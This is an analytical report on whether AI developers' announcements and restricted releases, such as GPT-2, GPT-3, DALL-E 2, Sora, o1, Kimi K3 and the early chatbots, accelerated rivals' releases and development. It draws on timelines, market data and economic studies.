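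The order of events is misleading in the other direction too. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, it said that the weights would follow. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), it made them available for download on a Monday, which must have been 27 July, judging by the other events in the article. That was three days after Anthropic launched Opus 5, so without the earlier announcement, the release could look like an attempt to win back attention from Anthropic.

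Moonshot is very unlikely to have started K3 in response to Fable 5. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which Moonshot denied. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who pointed out that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the outputs, train a model and release it. His point doesn't rule out that Moonshot used other models' outputs.

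K3 could still have affected which day Anthropic released Opus 5. Anthropic had a motive, since K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and Opus 5 came out at $5, half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic also normally reports results from a bug bounty in which outsiders try to trick the new model with hidden instructions, but according to the system card, the bounty for Opus 5 was "still being set up". That fits a slightly early launch, though it may have been an ordinary delay in a single test. To find out whether K3 moved the launch, we would need to know what date Anthropic had in mind on 15 July.

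### What investors thought had changed

Share prices are another way to look for an effect, because investors react within hours. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3. He didn't use R1's release date, because most of the reaction came several days later, after data on its adoption circulated. Each figure is the change in closing price from the first day of the period to the last.

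| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Period measured | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No figure | −1.8% |

The market as a whole fell equally far after R1 and K3, but different companies were hit hardest. DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 very cheaply, so investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips and sold Nvidia. K3 came with no such claim and cost about as much to use as other models near the frontier. Other Chinese developers, which sold similar models and had no large cloud or consumer business to fall back on, lost the most after its release. Taboga interprets this as a reaction to news that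 another credible supplier had emerged.

Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The results also depend on the choice of dates. The R1 period covers a single trading day, which he chose because commentators had identified it as the day of the reaction, while the K3 period covers two. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

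Even a perfect measurement of the share price reaction would show what investors expected to happen to profits, not what the companies then did. The fall in Zhipu's share price suggests that it had the most to lose from K3. That could have led Zhipu to bring forward its next model or made it harder to raise money for one, and the fall is consistent with either.

### Studies with a comparison group

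Economists have found better evidence in other industries, where they could compare companies that received some news with similar companies that did not.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied what drug companies do with their own projects when a competitor abandons one. A company then has more reason to continue because it faces one fewer competitor, but if the competitor's drug failed, the company's own drug may fail for the same reason. Choi's model includes the same two effects, but in the opposite directions.

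Krieger used difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies drop 4% of their projects in a normal quarter, and that the rate rises to 10% among companies that have just seen a close competitor fail. Over the same period, it rises to 5% among companies with no such news, perhaps because money is tight everywhere. The method subtracts this one-point rise from the six-point rise and attributes the remaining five percentage points to the news. In the real data, learning about the science mattered more than the reduced competition. When a competitor failed in the same market with the same technology, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project.

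This is good evidence that companies change their research in response to rivals' results, and that they respond most when the rival's project closely resembles their own. It applies only partly to AI. Drug projects have a known disease, a known mechanism and a public record of trials, so Krieger could match each project with its competitors. AI developers rarely reveal their current projects, and hardly ever their abandoned ones. Krieger also measured how often companies drop projects, and a company that quickly drops one after bad news won't necessarily speed one up after good news, especially if it is already using all the chips it can get.

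The other study is about disclosure itself. Until late 2000, the United States generally kept a patent application secret until it granted the patent. A law passed in 1999 made most applications public 18 months after filing, which brought disclosure forward by about two years. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The law did not affect the European patents, whereas anything that made a technology more popular in general should have affected both.

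After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, while more distantly related ones overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues take this as a sign that companies were duplicating less of each other's work. The law brought disclosure forward the most in fields where patents had taken longer to be granted, and listed companies in those fields increased their research spending by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

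So earlier disclosure can speed up followers, but a patent has to explain how an invention works, and AI launch announcements seldom do. The patent study is a better guide to what would happen if a developer published its training methods than to the effect of announcing Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. The study's 4% figure also comes from a permanent change in the law that affected thousands of companies. The effect of a single announcement is much harder to measure, because it involves one developer and a few rivals that are all growing quickly anyway.

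### Evidence from inside the companies

With so few developers, the best evidence about a particular announcement would be documents from the time, and the most direct is a launch calendar. If an Anthropic calendar dated 10 July put the release of Opus 5 on 24 July, then K3 didn't change the date. If the calendar instead gave 7 August, and a message of 17 July moved the launch to 24 July, then K3 brought the release forward by two weeks. Even then, K3 would not have changed the pace of development, because the model was the same.

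Budgets and staffing plans from before and after an announcement are the useful records for judging whether it changed the pace of development. Total spending reacts slowly because companies order chips and data centres long in advance. However, companies can move researchers or computing time between projects within days, and the minutes of the meeting where they decided to do so may record the reason.

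When documents don't explain the timing of a release, testimony can, but its reliability depends on who is speaking and when. An executive may want investors to think that the company responds to every rival, and regulators to think that it never rushes. A message sent to colleagues at the time is better evidence than an interview a year later, and sworn testimony is better than either if lawyers can check it against the messages.

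Knowing when outside evaluators received a model, and how long they had originally expected to keep it, would show whether a company had cut its testing short. The outward signs can be ambiguous. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got it immediately, but developers had to wait for API access because OpenAI was still adding cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios. OpenAI may have launched before it was quite ready because Anthropic had released a model the week before, or it may equally have planned from the start to give developers access last.

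## How quickly did rivals match earlier restricted models?

Most of the history of restricted AI models concerns OpenAI. Between 2019 and 2024, it repeatedly announced a model ahead of any other publicly known, then withheld part of it: the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3, almost all access to the image generator DALL-E 2 and the video generator Sora, and the reasoning of o1. Rivals matched each model, taking between seven weeks and nearly two years, depending on the model and on what counts as a match.

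### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. That day it published a paper, part of the code and the smallest of four versions, with about 120 million parameters. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that day.

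OpenAI didn't expect to be the only developer with a model like GPT-2 for long. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed people at OpenAI and in several of the groups that copied GPT-2. One OpenAI employee remembered reading a Google post from January 2019 that mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a similar model. He concluded that OpenAI should frame the debate before Google released something in the usual way. Google's disclosure therefore affected how OpenAI released GPT-2.

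A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began work on a similar model, Grover, in April and finished in late May. Grover specialised in fake news, and test readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published the training code and the smaller versions, but gave the largest only to researchers who asked by email. The lead author vetted them by googling their names. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers need to study a model to develop defences against it.

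In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of model. The project took him about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google donated computing time that he valued at around $43,000.

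Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that AI developers needed to get used to holding models back before they built dangerous ones. Leahy immediately changed his mind and did not publish the model. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so publishing it would have given away less than he and OpenAI had thought.

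On 20 August, OpenAI noted in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that they had adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model did slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests of word prediction and better than the second largest. They published it partly to show that OpenAI's release strategy didn't work, since two students with no experience in language modelling had defeated it.

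Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. According to Shevlane, the whole project used ten times that amount in free computing from Google because the students trained ten versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could have done it for under $10,000. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that the price of training a model of this class had fallen to around $20 by June 2024.

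Google had a commercial reason for its generosity. For a while, its own chips were much easier to use for training such models than NVIDIA's, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for them. Google's team asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. NVIDIA responded by publishing code for training very large models on its chips. It also built a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, but didn't publish the weights. OpenAI's restricted release had thus created an opportunity for companies that sold computing power and didn't need to sell a language model.

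In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and let users choose the style of its text, such as that of a Reddit conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hate, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. The Grover team then published its largest model too, saying that similar models were already available.

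In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. Readers had rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also said it was keeping to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August. However, an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

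Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" and estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model. Some companies held back out of respect for OpenAI or fear of bad press. OpenAI's partners at four research institutions used the time to study disinformation, extremist uses, bias and detection. But the announcement gave Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team a target, and the secrecy made it more attractive. Leahy told Shevlane that it was "much cooler to do something scary". Because these projects copied an existing capability, they show that the announcement helped GPT-2's capability spread faster, but not that it sped up progress at the frontier. NVIDIA's much larger model suggests that the restriction didn't slow that progress either.

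### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published a paper that gave the model's size and most of its training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights, but from June it let approved customers use the model over the internet. It dropped the waiting list for access on 18 November 2021.

The most detailed study of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022. He looked at nine models, including GPT-3, and spoke or wrote to about 30 experts. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, though researchers had to ask Meta for the weights. On the 14 tests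 that both Meta and OpenAI had reported, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, the largest difference Cottier still counted as a match.

DeepMind didn't publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, so for a year, anyone judging by public releases would have thought that DeepMind was still behind. A developer that keeps its response secret can match the leader long before the leader finds out, and the leader may keep thinking that its restrictions are working.

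Copying GPT-3 was slow mainly because it was expensive. Cottier estimates that computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals are $49 million and $6 million. Meta had better public software and newer chips, which could be up to six times more efficient. A follower that waited two years could therefore save most of the cost.

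| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier thinks each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. He estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries for a typical project of this kind, but he ranks expertise as the second-biggest obstacle. A core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, and few people had any such experience. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to replicate GPT-3, got free computing from a cloud company but only reached 20 billion parameters.

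Published details gave followers only modest help. Cottier estimates that a follower saves about 8% of the computing cost if a developer discloses all its training settings, or roughly half a million dollars on a project like Meta's. The settings in the GPT-3 paper saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers. Keeping such details secret therefore slows small followers more than it slows the leader's closest competitors.

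Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, but according to Cottier, they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Learning this from GPT-3 is the kind of encouragement that a rival's success provides in Choi's patent-race model. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier combines two readings of the trend in training compute with one researcher's opinion and concludes that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected.

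Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. On that estimate, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3, instead of in December 2020, with a range of January 2021 to June 2022. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun building larger language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, months before the GPT-3 paper. He said GPT-3 still "did add an organizational push". This suggests that the announcement accelerated a project already under way.

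A six-month acceleration would be a change in the pace of development, not just in the timing of releases, but the evidence for it is thin. Cottier couldn't tell whether the two companies had reacted to inside knowledge, to the paper or to the later excitement, and he warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than hard data. Although OpenAI had limited who could use GPT-3, early users showed everyone else what it could do by posting examples on Twitter, and most of the excitement began only then.

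### DALL-E 2 and Sora

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It published a paper on the method but at first gave access to only a few hundred people and put everyone else on a waiting list. On 23 May, 47 days later, Google described its own image generator, Imagen, and reported that human judges preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. That was far too short a time to start and finish such a project. Google didn't let the public use Imagen, so people waiting for DALL-E 2 couldn't use it instead.

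Two much smaller companies served those customers. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public on 12 July, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI had intended to release the model in stages, starting with a version on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after that version came out.

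Neither company got the basic idea from DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion grew out of a method that German academics published in December 2021, and Midjourney dates its first version to February 2022. Both could have been inspired by the original DALL-E, which OpenAI showed in January 2021 without releasing the model. Stable Diffusion came out 19 months after that announcement, but only four and a half months after DALL-E 2. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether one counts from the first demonstration of a capability or from the first model that did it well.

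OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after the release of Stable Diffusion. That release may have hastened the decision, but OpenAI had already begun inviting a million people from the list on 20 July, and it attributed the final step to improvements in its filters.

Sora followed a similar pattern with a longer wait. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI published clips of up to a minute that the model had made from written descriptions. It described the general design but said it was leaving out the details needed to build the model. Only safety testers and some artists and film-makers could use Sora at first. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou began letting people in China try its competing model, Kling, on 6 June. Luma AI opened Dream Machine to everyone on 12 June, and Runway showed Gen-3 Alpha on 17 June and made it available to customers within about two weeks. OpenAI released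 Sora to paying ChatGPT users in many countries on 9 December, almost ten months after showing it.

Runway had sold a video generator since 2023 and would presumably have built a better one anyway. Luma had been known for three-dimensional models of objects, so Dream Machine was a change of direction and is more plausibly a reaction to Sora. Four months might have been enough for a company with the right data and staff to retrain an existing model. But none of the three companies published its project's start date, so the launches could equally have come from work that began before February. Sora's design, a diffusion transformer, combined two well-known techniques and had been public since 2022. Sora's contribution was to show how much better the results became with scale, as GPT-3 had done for text.

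Sora also shows how hard it can be to tell caution from unreadiness. In October 2024, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave several reasons for the delay, including the need to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find enough computing power. If computing power was the main constraint, OpenAI could not have served the public in June even without safety concerns, and its caution had little to do with Kling and Luma's chance to release first.

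### o1 and its hidden reasoning

OpenAI restricted o1 differently, by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and gave paying users an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which helps it with mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its motives for hiding the full chain. Rivals could buy o1's answers, but not the full reasoning, which would have been most useful for training their own models.

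Still, OpenAI's announcement disclosed the valuable finding that o1 became more accurate both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, 69 days after the announcement. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model beat o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems but did worse on difficult science questions. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, and DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was roughly level with o1 in mathematics and science, according to Taboga.

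In its paper on R1, DeepSeek credits o1 as the first model to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought. But DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement learning method in a paper about mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. So DeepSeek already had an important method, and probably learned from o1 what it could achieve. The final stage, reinforcement learning, was also cheap. Taboga cites a later peer-reviewed account that put its computing cost at about $294,000, on top of an estimated $5.6 million for the base model. He notes that DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself, and that later analyses questioned them.

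R1 had fewer restrictions in almost every respect. Anyone could download the weights, build on them commercially and read the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1-preview. R1-Lite-Preview, a comparable model, had already shown its full reasoning in DeepSeek's public chat 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview with its reasoning hidden. On 31 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would show more of its models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's view. A week later, OpenAI began showing a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. OpenAI may have planned o3-mini's launch long before R1, but by Altman's account R1 influenced how much of the model's reasoning users could see.

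### Comparing the lags

The table gives the first rival that was comparable by some reasonable standard, whether or not anyone outside the rival company could use it.

| Model | Announced | Generally available | First comparable rival | Matching lag | What "comparable" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 | 189 days | Similar scores on most tests of word prediction |
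| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 18 November 2021, without the weights | Gopher, December 2020 | About 7 months | Better overall in Cottier's comparison; unpublished for a year |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | Imagen, 23 May 2022 | 47 days | Preferred by human judges in Google's own test; not open to the public |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024, for paying users in many countries | Kling, 6 June 2024 | 112 days | Realistic video from text, in the hands of outside users; no common test |
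| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 12 September (preview) and 5 December 2024 (full), for paying users | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 days | Ahead of o1-preview in mathematics and behind in science, by DeepSeek's figures |

The rows measure different things, so the later lags may only look shorter. GPT-2 has a test that outsiders could repeat, whereas only OpenAI and its chosen testers could run Sora in June 2024. If a match required a model whose weights outsiders could obtain, the lags would be 189 days for GPT-2, about 23 months for GPT-3, 138 days for DALL-E 2 and 130 days for o1. Sora's would be 292 days if one accepts HunyuanVideo, which the Chinese company Tencent published six days before OpenAI released Sora. By this measure, there is no steady trend, and GPT-3's lag stands out as the longest. GPT-3 was also the most expensive to copy relative to what most followers could afford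 at the time.

The choice of cases may make rivals look faster than they are. People remember DALL-E 2's waiting list because Stable Diffusion came out while the list was still in place. In 2019, Facebook declined to publish the code of its poker-playing program Pluribus, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. If no rival had ever matched Pluribus, there would be no lag to measure. Suppose that rivals match five of ten restricted models after six months and match none of the other five within three years. A history that covered only the matched models would give a lag of six months, although a model chosen at random from the ten would have only an even chance of being matched within three years.

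Unannounced matches make rivals look slower than they were. Gopher was kept secret for a year, and other companies may have built models that they never announced. All five cases also come from one developer in a period when it often published its methods, so they are a poor guide to how fast rivals could match a company that disclosed only scores.

### How much time did withholding buy?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in February 2019, which delayed unsupervised public use of the model by about six months. By not releasing the weights of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, it also kept the ability to monitor how people used those models and to block users. OpenAI later said that seeing no significant misuse during GPT-2's staged release had given it the confidence to publish the full model.

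There is much less evidence that restricting access gained OpenAI time over its strongest competitors. DeepMind didn't need GPT-3's weights to build Gopher, and Google didn't need a DALL-E 2 account to build Imagen. Keeping the results secret might have gained more time. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either the model's capabilities or the regularities that predicted them. His 90% range is again one to 18 months, but his central estimate is about as long as the whole delay OpenAI achieved by withholding GPT-2. OpenAI did delay the GPT-3 paper, by about four months on his estimate, and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine months. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

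How restricted a rival's version was depended largely on who built it. DeepMind and Google, which matched GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 first, gave the public less access than OpenAI did. Versions that the public could use came later, often from newcomers, and tended to have fewer restrictions. DALL-E 2 blocked sexual and violent pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion came with a filter that anyone running the model could switch off. This pattern was less clear in video, where Kling refused requests about topics sensitive to the Chinese government. In 2019, the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's lead by publishing only a small version of its GPT-2-like model, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk. In August 2021, however, it offered a model slightly larger than GPT-3 to anyone who signed up, three months before OpenAI ended its waiting list.

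## Did caution at Google and Anthropic make room for ChatGPT?

In 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that the general public couldn't freely use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and by some estimates it had 100 million users in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Google and Anthropic held back for different reasons, and according to the best-known reports about its timing, OpenAI hurried because it expected a competitor to launch. Both points count against the view, often expressed, that the episode proves a cautious company loses its market to a bolder one.

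### Google and LaMDA

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model for conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021, where it answered questions as the planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. *LaMDA* (2022), a technical paper published the following January, describes how Google had crowdworkers rate the model's answers for good sense, safety and groundedness, meaning whether known sources supported them. The workers labelled 48,348 responses for safety and judged about 14% unsafe in some way. Some workers were deliberately provoking the model, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer unsafe answers.

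Google disclosed a lot about LaMDA's methods but gave outsiders very little access. In August 2022, it began letting small groups in the United States try the model in an app that limited them to a few set activities, such as a conversation about dogs.

Google's executives explained their caution to staff in December 2022, after ChatGPT had become popular. One employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. People relied on Google for facts, and a chatbot that made things up could damage that trust. Dean also said that chat met a real need, 9to5Google (2022) reported. Google had a commercial reason to wait as well, because a chatbot that replaced a page of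 search results might have cost it advertising revenue.

Google was cautious about releasing chatbots before ChatGPT came out. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google had repeatedly refused to release a chatbot by Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, at least once because of concerns about safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT.

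### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic writes there that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

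Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the company had held back because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. In his view, "probably the world gained a few months", and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

Both accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when having had a chatbot first and held it back made Anthropic look capable and principled. They have some support. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, selected outside researchers had access to Claude from 2022, so the company did have a working model. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by holding it back, since the company was about a year old, had no consumer product, and might not have been able to serve millions of people.

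Amodei's "few months" is also a guess. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August 2022 and it had become as popular as ChatGPT later did, the rush would have started three months earlier. But Character.AI opened in September without starting a rush, so an early Claude might not have started one either.

### Why OpenAI hurried

The fullest account of OpenAI's decision is a June 2026 Reuters article, *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, in The Indian Express. Some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface. The company considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, it heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Sam Altman told staff to release one as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

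OpenAI certainly hurried. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Lenny's Newsletter that the launch came only ten days after the decision to go ahead. The evidence for the motive is weaker. Reuters relied on four unnamed people who spoke more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to go public and had reason to care how their rivalry was portrayed.

Still, the claim predates 2026. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and had also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. In November 2023, The Atlantic named Anthropic as the feared rival. The three articles may share some sources, so they may not be independent confirmations.

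Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembered more hesitation. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, the executives spent an entire meeting weeks before the launch discussing whether to release ChatGPT, and "people were not 100% sure" that it was worthwhile. This account and the Reuters one can both be true if the meeting took place before the executives heard the rumours, or if the rumours persuaded them to launch.

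If Reuters is right, the prospect of competition brought forward the release of OpenAI's chatbot by up to three and a half months. It didn't speed up the development of the underlying model, because OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT in early 2022. OpenAI thought Anthropic would soon release a chatbot, so it wasn't taking advantage of Anthropic's absence from the market.

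Anthropic's secrecy failed in an unhelpful way, because OpenAI learned that a rival chatbot existed but apparently not that Anthropic meant to wait. In a discussion of Anthropic's essay *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspected that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but put the chance at only about 30%. Another replied that a model speeds up the race less if competitors merely hear about it than if the developer promotes it in public demonstrations, and much less than if the developer releases it. That ranking seems right in general, but in this case a rumour may have been enough to speed up ChatGPT's release.

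### The launches that followed

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. It declared a "code red" and scrambled to release a chatbot called Bard, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. The term "code red" comes from a December 2022 New York Times report that Google had moved staff from research and other departments to work on AI products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he hadn't issued a code red himself, though others in the company might have used the term.

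| Product | Announced | Days after ChatGPT | Who could use it at first | What the developer already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 6 February 2023 | 68 | Trusted testers; a public waiting list opened on 21 March | LaMDA, shown in May 2021 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023 | 104 | Businesses and developers who applied | A first version from spring 2022 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 104 | Paying ChatGPT users | A model trained by August 2022 |
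| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March 2023 | 106 | Invited users; the Chinese public from 31 August | Ernie language models, the first from 2019 |

All four developers had the main ingredients before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", according to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, and this is very likely true of Bard and Ernie Bot. ChatGPT probably had less influence on the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had already considered releasing in March. Amodei says Anthropic released Claude because the race it had wanted to avoid had already begun.

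Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories is better evidence than Bard's launch date that ChatGPT also affected development. Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, and the merged laboratory then built the Gemini models. Google might have merged them eventually anyway, but ChatGPT gave it an urgent reason to stop dividing its researchers and chips between two competing efforts.

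Bard also showed that Google's worries about its reputation had been reasonable. An advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT made similar mistakes, but people were more forgiving of a start-up's free experiment.

### Was Anthropic's delay a signal?

In October 2023, CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which presents Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. A costly signal is a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it doesn't keep its word. CSET argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue until another company had released a similar product. The paper classes the lost revenue as an "installment cost", which the sender bears over time. Helen Toner, a co-author,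 was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out.

Suppose an early release is worth 10 to any company with a finished chatbot, and a reputation for restraint is worth 6. A company that cares only about profit releases the chatbot, since 10 is more than 6. A company that also values a slower race at 5 holds back, since 6 + 5 is more than 10. An observer who sees a company hold back can infer that it cares about more than profit. However, a company with no finished chatbot loses nothing by waiting and could claim the same reputation.

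*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", and also asks what makes other companies notice a signal and respond appropriately. Anthropic's delay was hard to fake, because outsiders had used Claude, but the company doesn't seem to have explained it publicly until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's restraint would have mattered most, but it had apparently heard only that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and responded by launching its own. CSET itself warns that observers can misread signals, and a signal can't persuade a competitor to wait if the competitor never receives it or mistakes it for preparation to launch.

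Anthropic could have announced in summer 2022 that it had a strong chatbot and would hold it back for a year, or until someone else released one. That would have made its restraint public, but every rival would also have learned that such a chatbot was worth building. A developer that withholds a model to avoid starting a race can't easily get credit for its restraint at the time without encouraging the race.

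The delay may have had more influence on people who learned of it afterwards. Some commenters on LessWrong gave Anthropic credit for passing up the investment and publicity that an early launch could have brought. Such a reputation might help a company recruit or make its promises more believable to regulators, but it is easy to lose. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave the impression that they would release only "second-best" models and then, from Claude 3 Opus onwards, released models that advanced the frontier.

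### What did waiting cost?

OpenAI beat Google and Anthropic to first place with consumers and has kept much of its lead. In late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman urges ‘code red’ ChatGPT push as rivals move in*. The real gap was larger, since a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. UnHerd reported that OpenAI's Turley claimed ChatGPT accounts for about 70% of all use of AI assistants, though that is the company's own figure.

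Google and Anthropic might not have won ChatGPT's users even if they had launched first. When Anthropic released Claude, it sold access mainly to businesses and developers, and it didn't open a chat website to consumers until July 2023. Google could advertise Bard to billions of people but still didn't catch up quickly. Both facts make it less likely that a few months of caution decided the market.

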